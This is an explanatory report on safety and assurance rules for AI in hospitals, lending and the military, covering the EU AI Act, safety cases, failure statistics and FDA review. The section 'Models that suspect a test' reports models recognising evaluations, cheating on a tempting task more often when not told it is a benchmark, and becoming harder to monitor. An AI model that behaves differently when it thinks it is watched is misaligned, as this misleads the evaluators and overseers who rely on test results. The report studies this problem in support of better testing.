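# Safety and assurance requirements for AI in healthcare, finance and national security

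## What is AI assurance, and what makes a requirement enforceable?

AI assurance is the work of showing that an AI system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It aims to produce justified confidence, meaning confidence based on evidence that other people can check. Hospitals, banks and armed forces relied on similar work long before machine learning, such as device approvals, independent reviews of credit models and weapons trials. An assurance requirement is a rule directing someone to do this work. Some are statutes backed by large fines, and others are published advice that a company may ignore.

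A program that scans hospital records and alerts nurses to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may miss a case, so the patient gets antibiotics hours late. The patient is ill, probably doesn't know the program exists, and cannot find out how many cases it misses. A bank's lending model may wrongly rate a self-employed applicant as likely to default. The applicant receives a refusal, perhaps with a stock reason, and cannot examine the model or how it treated similar people. Software that analyses drone video may label a farm truck as a rocket launcher, and an officer may then approve a strike. The people in the truck may not survive, and they never had access to the software or its test results, which are probably secret.

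In each case, the person harmed did not choose the system, and the hospital, bank or military unit that chose it often relies on the vendor's own figures. Someone else therefore has to check the system on that person's behalf and needs the power to do so.

### The vocabulary of checking

In engineering, verification means checking that a system was built to its specification. If the specification for the sepsis program calls for an alert within five minutes of an abnormal blood result, a tester feeds in abnormal results and times the alerts. Validation means checking that the system does what its users need in real use, for instance whether night nurses who already hear dozens of alarms an hour treat sepsis sooner with the program than without it. A system can pass verification and fail validation because the specification may be wrong.

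Both checks depend on the intended use, which is the purpose, users and setting the maker specifies for the system. Tests on adult wards provide very little evidence of how a system will perform in a children's hospital. EU law calls the intended use the "intended purpose" and defines it by what the maker states in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The maker writes the intended use, and it often determines which rules apply.

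Evidence also goes out of date. Drift is a change over time in the data or setting that makes a model less accurate. For example, a lending model trained on data from borrowers in years of low interest rates may misjudge borrowers after rates rise, even if nobody has changed its code. Change control is the set of rules for which deliberate changes to an approved system need fresh testing or fresh approval. A new screen colour can be released without retesting, while a target-recognition model retrained on desert imagery must be tested again. A developer may gather all of this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

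### Degrees of legal force

An instruction such as "test the model before use" can appear in a statute, a contract or a leaflet, and the type of document determines who can act when someone disregards it.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Usual sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Statute or regulation | A regulator, a prosecutor, the courts | Fines, recall, a ban on sale, sometimes prosecution |
| Licence condition | The authority that grants the licence | Restriction, suspension or loss of the licence |
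| Military order or directive | The chain of command, military courts | Discipline, removal from post, refusal to field the system |
| Contract term | The other party to the contract | Withheld payment, damages, termination |
| Guidance | Nobody directly | None by itself, though a supervisor or court may cite it |
| Voluntary standard | Nobody, unless a law, licence or contract adopts it | Loss of a certificate |

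Statutes, licence conditions and military orders are binding requirements because an authority can penalise a breach. A contract is also binding, but only on its parties. A hospital can sue the vendor of a faulty sepsis alert under their agreement, but it can also decide not to. The patient is usually not a party to that agreement and, once injured, has to rely on the general law of negligence or product liability.

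Rules also move up and down this table. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are voluntary. But a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the EU's AI law, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha explains in a note on that law, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. Most companies will therefore treat such a standard as the rule. A regulator can also make a binding requirement weaker in practice by announcing that it will not enforce it, even though it still applies in law. This is called enforcement discretion.

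### Four parts of an enforceable duty

An enforceable requirement needs a defined duty-holder, a standard that someone can check, an authority with access to the evidence, and a consequence for breach. "AI in hospitals should be safe and fair" has none of these. "The manufacturer must report any death within ten days" has the first two, and becomes enforceable once an authority can inspect the manufacturer's files and fine it for failing to report.

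Rules on access to evidence are easy to overlook, and recent EU legislation shows how much drafting they take. The EU AI Act of 2024 sets duties for AI across most of the economy. National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, enforce most of it. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, directly supervises certain systems, chiefly those whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, specifies what the AI Office may do. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order a company to give them access to the AI system and to keep the data they need.

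The amendment also distinguishes a "simple request" for information from a request by formal decision. A company may decline a simple request, but it faces a fine if it answers falsely. If it ignores a formal decision, the AI Office can impose penalties for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase these penalties. The Office can also accept a company's commitments and make them binding, and breaking them then carries the same fines as breaking the law.

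### What the EU AI Act asks of high-risk systems

The Act is a single binding law that applies across sectors; neither the United States, at federal level, nor the United Kingdom has an equivalent. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in every member state. It bans a few practices, requires transparency about others (a chatbot must disclose that it is a machine) and places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. It imposes no requirements on most AI systems. The European Commission's published FAQ cites an estimate, made while the Act was being drafted, that 85% of systems would face none. Makers of general-purpose models have a separate set of duties.

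Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The hospital or bank that uses the system is a "deployer" and has fewer duties.

The provider must first run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. *Article 9*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires the provider to identify the known and foreseeable risks of the intended purpose, estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse, evaluate risks that monitoring reveals after sale, and adopt measures to address all of these risks. The provider must also test the system before it reaches the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed beforehand. The thresholds must suit the intended purpose, but Article 9 gives no figures. If a company decides in advance that its sepsis alert must catch 70% of cases,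 and the alert then catches 72%, the company has tested as the article requires, but it is harder to establish whether 70% was a suitable threshold. The article also requires someone to judge the remaining risk acceptable, but doesn't specify who. Legislators left much of this detail to the harmonised standards, which is why the late arrival of those standards caused so much trouble.

The other design requirements follow a similar pattern:

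- Data for training, validation and testing must be relevant to the purpose and representative of the people concerned.
- The system must log events automatically, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure.
- Human overseers must be able to understand the output, disregard it and stop the system.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must be appropriate to the purpose, and the provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions.

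Before sale, the provider puts the system through a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. For most stand-alone uses, the provider does this check itself. The European Union currently foresees outside assessment bodies for only one stand-alone category, biometric systems such as face recognition. Change control also applies, since a substantial modification can require a new assessment, according to the European Commission.

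After sale, the provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, according to Springlex's *Article 72*. This monitoring is the Act's main defence against drift. The provider must also report serious incidents to the national authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the report is due within 15 days of the company learning of the incident, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days for the most widespread cases. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

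Providers and deployers that breach their main duties under the EU AI Act face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (*Chapter XII*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). *Remedies and penalties*, a reproduction of the consolidated text, states that anyone who suspects an infringement may also complain to a market surveillance authority. The rejected loan applicant also has a right to an explanation of the part the system played in the decision. This right applies to the stand-alone uses on the Act's list, so a patient whose doctor relied on an AI medical device generally does not have it.

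### Credit scoring and medical devices

A system can enter the high-risk category by two routes, and finance and healthcare mostly take different ones.

The first route is a list of sensitive uses. *Annex III*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, includes systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness and systems that price life and health insurance. It does not include lending to companies, and it expressly excludes fraud detection. A bank cannot easily avoid the rules by putting a credit model inside a bigger product, because the Commission's draft guidelines treat a broad-purpose system with one high-risk function as high-risk as a whole, according to the law firm William Fry in *High Risk AI in Financial Services*. The Act exempts listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile individuals, as Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur,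 notes in *High-risk AI systems*. Scoring a person's credit is hard to do without profiling them. A lender must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before it starts using such a system.

High-risk medical AI mostly qualifies through the second route, existing product law. Under this route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and product law requires an independent body to assess that product. Many medical devices meet both conditions. The provider follows the conformity procedure set by device law, and the assessor also checks the AI requirements. Emergency triage systems are on the Annex III list too, but if one is also a medical device under the second route, the device procedure takes precedence.

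The 2026 amendment somewhat relaxed the rules for this second route. A component that only assists users or improves efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. The Commission must also adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that reduce AI Act duties where product law already gives equal or better protection. Incident reporting already works this way. For medical devices, Article 73 limits AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights and leaves deaths and injuries to the reporting system in device law. This avoids duplicate reporting, but it also means that AI Act reports alone can't be used to count the harm from medical AI in Europe.

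### The military exclusion

The target-recognition system falls outside all of this. *Article 2 Scope* exempts AI sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, gives the reasons. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the legislators considered public international law the better framework for AI in warfare. International law binds states in how they fight, but it has no equivalent of the AI Office, with officials who can enter a contractor's premises and demand the test data.

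Because of the word "exclusively", an image-analysis tool that a company sells to both an army and a police force stays within the Act for its police use. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, finds the exclusion at odds with EU case law. It also notes that national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to separate from public security, which it covers. Intelligence services and police forces, for example, often pursue the same suspects with the same software.

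### The 2026 delay

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The postponed articles include those that define the high-risk category, so other duties in the Act that depend on that category, such as incident reporting, do not yet apply in practice either.

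The European Union said it delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems mainly because the harmonised standards were late, as were the national authorities and assessment bodies. Companies would have had to comply without knowing what compliance required, and at a higher cost than legislators had expected. The Commission had first proposed to start the countdown to application only once standards were available, with a final deadline, as the trade body Leaseurope recounts in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

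Waiting is reasonable in one respect: a duty with no checkable standard and no working authority lacks two of the four parts, and enforcing it would have been haphazard. But patients and borrowers go up to 16 months longer without the protection while use of the systems spreads. The new timetable also does not guarantee that the standards will be ready. Under the amendment's preamble, the Commission "should" have the supporting measures in place in time, but it faces no penalty if it does not.

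The treatment of older systems is harder to defend. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a company that sells one unit before the deadline can go on selling identical units afterwards. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final compliance date, 2 August 2030. A private bank that puts a lending model into service in November 2027 could therefore run it for years outside the high-risk rules, provided it doesn't significantly change the design. Drift does its damage when a model runs unchanged for years. The exemption also gives the bank a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that would make the model more accurate, because the full set of duties would then apply.

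## How much evidence does it take to show that an AI system is safe enough?

The amount of evidence needed depends mainly on how rare failures have to be and how closely the tests match real use. A test score alone can't show that a system is safe enough. For example, a sepsis alert that catches 90% of cases may work well as a backup for attentive nurses but poorly as a replacement for them. Safety engineers therefore include test results in a safety case, which sets out what the results are meant to prove and under what conditions.

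### Building a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim specific enough that evidence could disprove it. Developers break this claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence. They must also state their assumptions and look for defeaters, which are findings that would mean the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. The example below is a much simplified safety case for the sepsis alert, with invented figures.

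| Part | Sepsis alert on adult wards |
|---|---|
| Claim | The alert misses fewer than 1 in 10 sepsis cases, and a nurse sees the patient within 30 minutes of an alert |
| Argument | Treatment comes late if the model misses the case, the message gets lost or the nurse responds slowly, so the developer shows that each is rare enough |
| Evidence | The model missed 42 of 600 past cases; a month of delivery logs; timed responses on two wards |
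| Assumptions | Blood results reach the patient's record within an hour; staffing stays at its present level |
| Possible defeater | The model relies on orders for antibiotics, which mean that a doctor already suspects infection |

The defeater could invalidate the whole case. The model may have found 558 of the 600 patients, but if it identified them by their antibiotic orders, it would mostly alert nurses to people whom a doctor was already treating. Developers have little incentive to search for problems like this, which is one reason to have an outsider read the case. The hospital can use the assumptions to decide what to monitor. If it moves its blood tests to an outside laboratory and results start to take four hours, the claim loses its support even though the software hasn't changed.

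The University of York has published a method for building such cases for machine learning, known as AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. For a system that looks for cancer in X-ray images, they would run roughly as follows:

1. Scoping: the developer decides which safety requirements fall on the machine-learning component. This depends partly on how closely a clinician will check each result.
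2. Requirements: the developer turns them into measurable targets, such as rates of true and false positives, taking account of how well human experts do the same task.
3. Data: the developer specifies what data the model needs, including which types of X-ray machine, then collects it and checks it against that specification.
4. Learning: the developer trains the model and tests it internally.
5. Verification: testers who did not build the model try it on data that the developers have never seen. Developers with access to that data might fix the particular images in it and leave the general weakness in place.
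6. Deployment: the developer installs the model in the wider system, tests it in realistic scenarios and monitors whether the assumptions still hold.

Each stage produces part of the argument, and a bad result can send the developer back to an earlier stage. If the model fails verification on images from one make of scanner, the developer may need to collect more data or narrow the claim. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a complete AMLAS safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency brake, reports that the process produces 34 separate items of evidence.

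AMLAS relies on domain experts or regulators to set the acceptable level of risk, much as Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires thresholds without giving figures. Hawkins and colleagues wrote the method mainly for classifiers that learn once from labelled examples. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model because the first stage requires a description of the operating environment, and the model's maker cannot describe every place where customers will use it.

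### The statistics of rare failure

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for *p* to find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. This 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, gives the bound as 13.9% after 20 trials with no failures and 5.8% after 50.

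A tester needs about 300 trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 100. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) puts the figure at 299 for tests that try to provoke harmful answers from a model, and notes that AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts for this purpose, is large enough. The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the target rate, so a target of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, nearly 60 times as many as AdvBench provides.

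Only trials in which the failure could occur count towards the total. For example, an alert can only miss sepsis in a patient who has it. If 1% of admitted patients develop sepsis, a hospital needs 30,000 admissions to collect 300 relevant trials, and three million admissions to collect 30,000 trials. A hospital that admits 30,000 people a year would take a century to reach three million admissions.

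A system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. With a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, it would get through 30,000 trials without a failure only 5% of the time. At half that failure rate it would pass about 22% of the time, and at a tenth of it about 74%.

Mathematical proof can replace some of this counting. Hawkins and colleagues cite a neural network for avoiding collisions between drones, whose developers proved that it gives no inconsistent alerts within defined regions. However, a proof covers only the property that someone has managed to specify. Researchers can prove that small changes to the pixels of one image won't change a camera system's output, but this reveals very little about how the system performs in rain.

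#### What a failure or a change does to the count

A single failure makes the test much longer. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of software agents that learn by trial and error, gives figures for an easier target, a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. Meeting it takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. For the 1 in 10,000 target at 95% confidence, one failure raises the number of trials needed from about 30,000 to about 47,000.

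The developer will usually fix the fault that caused the failure, but the repaired system is a new system, and in principle its count of trials starts again at zero. The same applies to any update that could affect that kind of failure. *Physical AI* notes that even changing how often a robot's controller acts, or how much of its recent past it uses, alters the system that the tester evaluated. If every small update needed 30,000 new trials, nobody could maintain the software, so developers have to argue that certain changes can't matter. Regulators sometimes agree to such changes in advance, as with predetermined change control plans for medical devices.

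A change of setting has the same effect, even if the software stays the same. The formula assumes that testers draw their cases at random from real use, but *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that testers often already have a set of cases that does not match the pattern of real use. A bound that holds at one hospital may therefore fail at another, or at the same hospital a few months later. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of models that predicted deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. These models were highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which changed with the number of free beds. Banks use drift measures to look for such shifts in their credit models, and armed forces run operational tests to see how weapons perform outside the test range.

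#### Trials that share a cause

Thirty thousand trials may also provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent trials would. Suppose the maker of the target-recognition software tests it without an error on 30,000 frames of drone video, 1,000 from each of 30 flights. The frames from one flight share the same weather, terrain and camera, so if the software can handle one of them, it can probably handle most of the others.

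Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. With 1,000 frames per flight and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 frames count as about 300 independent ones. This raises the upper bound from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 100. If the test produced no failures, the tester cannot estimate *ρ* from the results and has to assume a value and defend it in the safety case.

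System designers can make the same mistake. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of video frames, and suggest that the car take a majority vote over several consecutive frames. A vote over five frames would be right 94% of the time if errors in different frames were independent, but it adds nothing if glare blinds the camera for all five.

AI developers often publish results without the details a reader needs to check for this. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited a selection of these results. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task, and an Anthropic result counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each, so neither number can be used as *n* in the formula without adjustment. According to the audit, a 0% reported without a total or a rounding rule also might not mean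 zero failures.

### Why most alarms can be false

Developers can also make a clean record easier to get by adjusting the system, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) raises the possibility that they have already calibrated it to pass. For example, a sepsis alert that goes off for every patient never misses a case. But it also sets off false alarms, and when the condition is rare, even a fairly accurate alert produces a great many of them.

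Suppose a sepsis alert has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it goes off for 90% of patients who have sepsis, and 90% specificity, meaning that it stays silent for 90% of those who do not. If 1% of patients have sepsis, then 100 out of 10,000 have it, and the alert finds 90 of them. It also goes off for 990 of the 9,900 patients without sepsis. Nurses therefore receive 1,080 alarms, of which 1 in 12 is true.

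The general formula for the share of true alarms is

(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

Here, the probability that a flagged patient has the condition is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or 0.083. A single accuracy figure hides this, since a program that never raised an alarm would be correct for 99% of these patients.

If each alarm takes a nurse ten minutes to check, the 1,080 alarms take 180 hours, 165 of them spent on patients without sepsis. A nurse who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 11 times out of 12, so staff learn from experience to take the alarms less seriously. If they end up checking only half, more or less at random, the hospital catches 45 of the 100 cases through the alert, while the vendor can still truthfully advertise 90% sensitivity. Testing the model alone won't reveal this, so the hospital has to measure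 what nurses do with the alarms.

Raising specificity to 99% helps a lot. With everything else unchanged, 48% of alarms are then true. Using the alert where sepsis is more common also helps. In an intensive care unit where 10% of patients have sepsis, half of the original system's alarms are true. Because the same software can be useful in one unit and a nuisance in another, a safety case has to state the prevalence it assumes. Security agencies face a harder version of the problem because their targets are rarer. If 1 traveller in 10,000 is a suspect, a screening system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity produces about 1,100 alarms for each true one.

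### What an average hides

Suppose the alert catches 900 of 1,000 sepsis cases in a large trial. Of the 1,000 patients, 50 take drugs that suppress the immune system, and such patients may develop sepsis without the usual fever. The alert might catch 874 of the other 950 cases (92%) but only 26 of these 50 (52%). Researchers who look only at the overall rate of 90% will miss this difference. To report the groups separately, they need records of who takes the drugs.

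Reporting results separately for each group also means fewer cases per result, which raises the upper bound under the 3/*n* rule. Even if the alert had caught all 50 of these patients, the upper bound on its miss rate for them would be 5.8%, compared with about 0.3% if it had caught all 1,000 patients in the full sample. The evidence is therefore weakest for small groups, and a developer who wants equal confidence for every group has to recruit far more patients from the small ones than a random sample would contain.

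The groups that matter may be defined by equipment rather than by patients' characteristics. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a cancer-screening model may perform differently on different X-ray machines, or on the same machine with different settings, and they require the developer to define which machines and settings are allowed. Otherwise, a hospital with an older scanner might treat a good national average as evidence of how well the model works for its own patients.

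### What a human checker adds

Developers and lawmakers often rely on a person to catch the errors an AI system still makes, which is why the EU AI Act provides for human overseers. If a model and a doctor working alone each missed 10% of cases, and their misses were independent, together they would miss only 1%.

That multiplication works only if the model and the doctor make mistakes independently. They probably don't, since a case that is hard for the model is often hard for the doctor too. The model's answer also influences the doctor, because people tend to accept an automated recommendation and overlook evidence against it (automation bias).

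A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 tested how errors in ChatGPT's advice affected the diagnoses of 44 doctors. Each doctor had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice on each. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average score of 73.3% for these doctors, against 84.9% for those given error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors given flawed advice got their first-choice diagnosis right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the others. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the doctors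 did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The gap probably understates the effect of a wrong answer, because half of the cases in the flawed group came with sound advice. But the trial had no group without AI, and some of the gap may reflect the help that good advice gave the comparison group. The trial therefore cannot show how much worse the misled doctors did than they would have without AI.

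Experience gives specialists some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The review cautions against applying these numbers directly to practice, since the AI was simulated. Its 30% error rate on the last 40 mammograms was also high. If a real system erred much less often, radiologists might trust it more and scrutinize its rare errors less.

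Better design can recover some of the loss. In a later trial with 72 doctors, again with errors in half of the cases, one group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each answer, derived from three language models of different families. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The benefit depends on the rating models detecting ChatGPT's errors, because an error they all miss reaches the doctor with a green rating.

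In a safety case, "a clinician reviews every result" is a claim that needs its own evidence. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to consider automation bias when deciding how much to rely on a human for safety. The most direct evidence comes from inserting known errors into the AI's output and counting how many the staff catch.

### Models that suspect a test

These calculations all assume that a system behaves the same way in testing as in use. A conventional credit model does, because the same inputs always produce the same score. But the text of a task given to a general-purpose model may contain clues that the task is artificial, and the model can respond to them. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

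The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, tests leading models before release. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that monitoring depends on had weakened. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that some had weakened faster than the researchers anticipated. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the findings on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American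 level within months.

The 96% figure covers only whether a model suspects a test, and a model can suspect one without behaving differently. Anthropic has tried to measure the effect of that suspicion on a model's choices, using tools that read its internal states. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete decision in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Evaluators would need that information to correct the test scores.

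One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single artificial task. But if the Fable 5.2 rates are right, a tester who ran the task 20 times with the added line would have almost a one in four chance of seeing no cheating, compared with about one in 4,000 without it.

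For such models, the 3/*n* rule bounds the failure rate only in situations that the model treats as possible tests. Suppose a developer records 3,000 clean runs, which would normally support a bound of 1 in 1,000. If the model appeared to suspect a test in 2,880 of them, the other 120 support a bound of only 1 in 40 for situations where it suspects no test. Even that bound may be too low, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down. The developer can still use the 2,880 runs, but only with evidence that the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test.

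Testers can try to make their tests more realistic. AISI has built a tool on Petri, Anthropic's open-source test framework, that imitates the working environment of a coding agent inside an AI company. AISI found that models mentioned the possibility of a test much less often there than in Petri itself. A hospital or bank can also use what Hawkins and colleagues call shadow deployment, in which the new system handles live cases alongside the existing one, and staff compare the two systems' answers without acting on the new system's. Because the cases are real, they contain no staged details that the model could detect. But this method is slow, and demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 still takes about 30,000 cases.

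## How is medical AI checked before and after it reaches patients?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks most medical AI by comparing it with a similar product already on the market. After that, it relies mainly on the maker's quality controls and on reports of harm. European regulators start from the maker's clinical evidence instead, and the United Kingdom is deciding on its approach.

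To see how the American system works, suppose a company has built a program that marks possible lung nodules on chest X-rays. Nodules are small spots on the lung. Most are harmless, but a few are early cancers. A radiologist looks at the marked image and decides whether the patient needs a further scan.

### How software becomes a medical device

The FDA can regulate software only if the software meets the legal definition of a device, which depends on its intended use. A university lab could use the same neural network to sort old X-rays for a research project without involving the FDA. The network becomes a device once the company sells it for finding nodules in patients. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition in 2016, including administrative tools, programs that only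 store or display certain results, and some software that advises clinicians. The nodule detector is still a device because it interprets an image.

The intended use of software also determines its device type. Radiology software that marks suspicious spots is a medical image analyser. If it also scores how likely a spot is to be cancer, it belongs to a different type, and if it moves urgent X-rays to the top of the radiologist's list, it is triage software. One network might do all of these jobs, but the company needs separate evidence for each claim, because a test of how many nodules the program finds is weak evidence that its cancer scores are right. In April 2026, the FDA refused to treat detection and diagnosis software as interchangeable, as Carey recounts in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

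### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Many Class I devices need no review before sale. Most others go through one of three review routes.

| Route | Which devices | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the earlier one |
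| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device on the market | The likely benefits outweigh the risks, given the controls the FDA sets for that type |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | High risk | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence, which usually includes clinical trials |

The nodule detector would almost certainly take the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device has the same intended use as an earlier one, called the predicate. If the technology differs, the company must also show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that its device performs at least as well as the predicate. For a detector, the company usually tests the program on X-rays in which experts have already confirmed the nodules. It may also have radiologists read the same X-rays with and without the program to see whether it helps them.

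The reliance on similarity goes back to 1976, when Congress first required the FDA to review devices before sale. Thousands were already in use, and the FDA could not require full trials for all of them. Congress allowed new devices to be sold if they were equivalent to the old ones. A predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, so a chain of comparisons can go back decades.

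This approach saves a lot of work, but it compares a product with its predecessor rather than a fixed standard. If the predicate finds 85% of nodules, a new program that finds 85% can qualify, even if the best program on sale finds 95%. Small losses can also build up. If five successive devices were each accepted as equivalent while finding 1% fewer nodules than the one before, the last would find about 5% fewer than the original.

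De Novo is the route for the first device of its kind. The FDA sets conditions for the new type, such as particular tests or warnings, and later products can use the first device as their predicate. Premarket approval is the most demanding route, and few AI products take it. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them through 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service. As of June 2026, none appeared to use generative AI, though in March the FDA gave a patient-facing app from RecovryAI "breakthrough" status, which brings closer contact with reviewers.

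Even when companies submit test results, the tests often use existing records. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) told the FDA that developers had trained most imaging models on retrospective data alone and that prospective trials remained scarce. A retrospective test, which uses X-rays already on file, can show how many known nodules a program finds, but not whether patients get treated sooner because a busy radiologist uses it.

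#### An attempt to skip the review

RSNA was responding to a petition from the radiology AI company Harrison.ai, which in October 2025 asked the FDA to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) under certain conditions. A company with one clearance could then have sold further products of the same type without a new review. It would have assessed the risk itself and written a monitoring plan based on that assessment, but the petition included no way for the FDA to evaluate these plans. Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the exemption.

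The FDA supported its refusal with a review of every product it had cleared over several years under one code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It had put all of these applications on hold at some point, each time partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results. Many of the applicants already held a clearance for similar software. This is strong evidence that experienced companies do not reliably get the testing right on their own, although a problem with the testing does not always mean the device is flawed.

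The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice if the software got worse. The FDA disagreed, because the radiologist often does not know the true answer either. For instance, it may take a biopsy to find out whether the software was right about a suspicious mammogram. The nodule detector's worst errors are the nodules it leaves unmarked. A radiologist who also overlooks one has no reason to suspect the program until the patient returns with a larger tumour.

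### Checks after sale

Every device maker, whatever the route, must run a quality system, which is a set of documented procedures for designing, testing, changing and repairing its products. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's rules for these systems have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes. This change made a voluntary standard binding. The maker of the nodule detector must record which data it trained each version on, how it tested that version and what it did about complaints. FDA inspectors can ask to see these records.

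The maker must also tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably contribute to either if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report a death to the FDA and the maker within ten working days.

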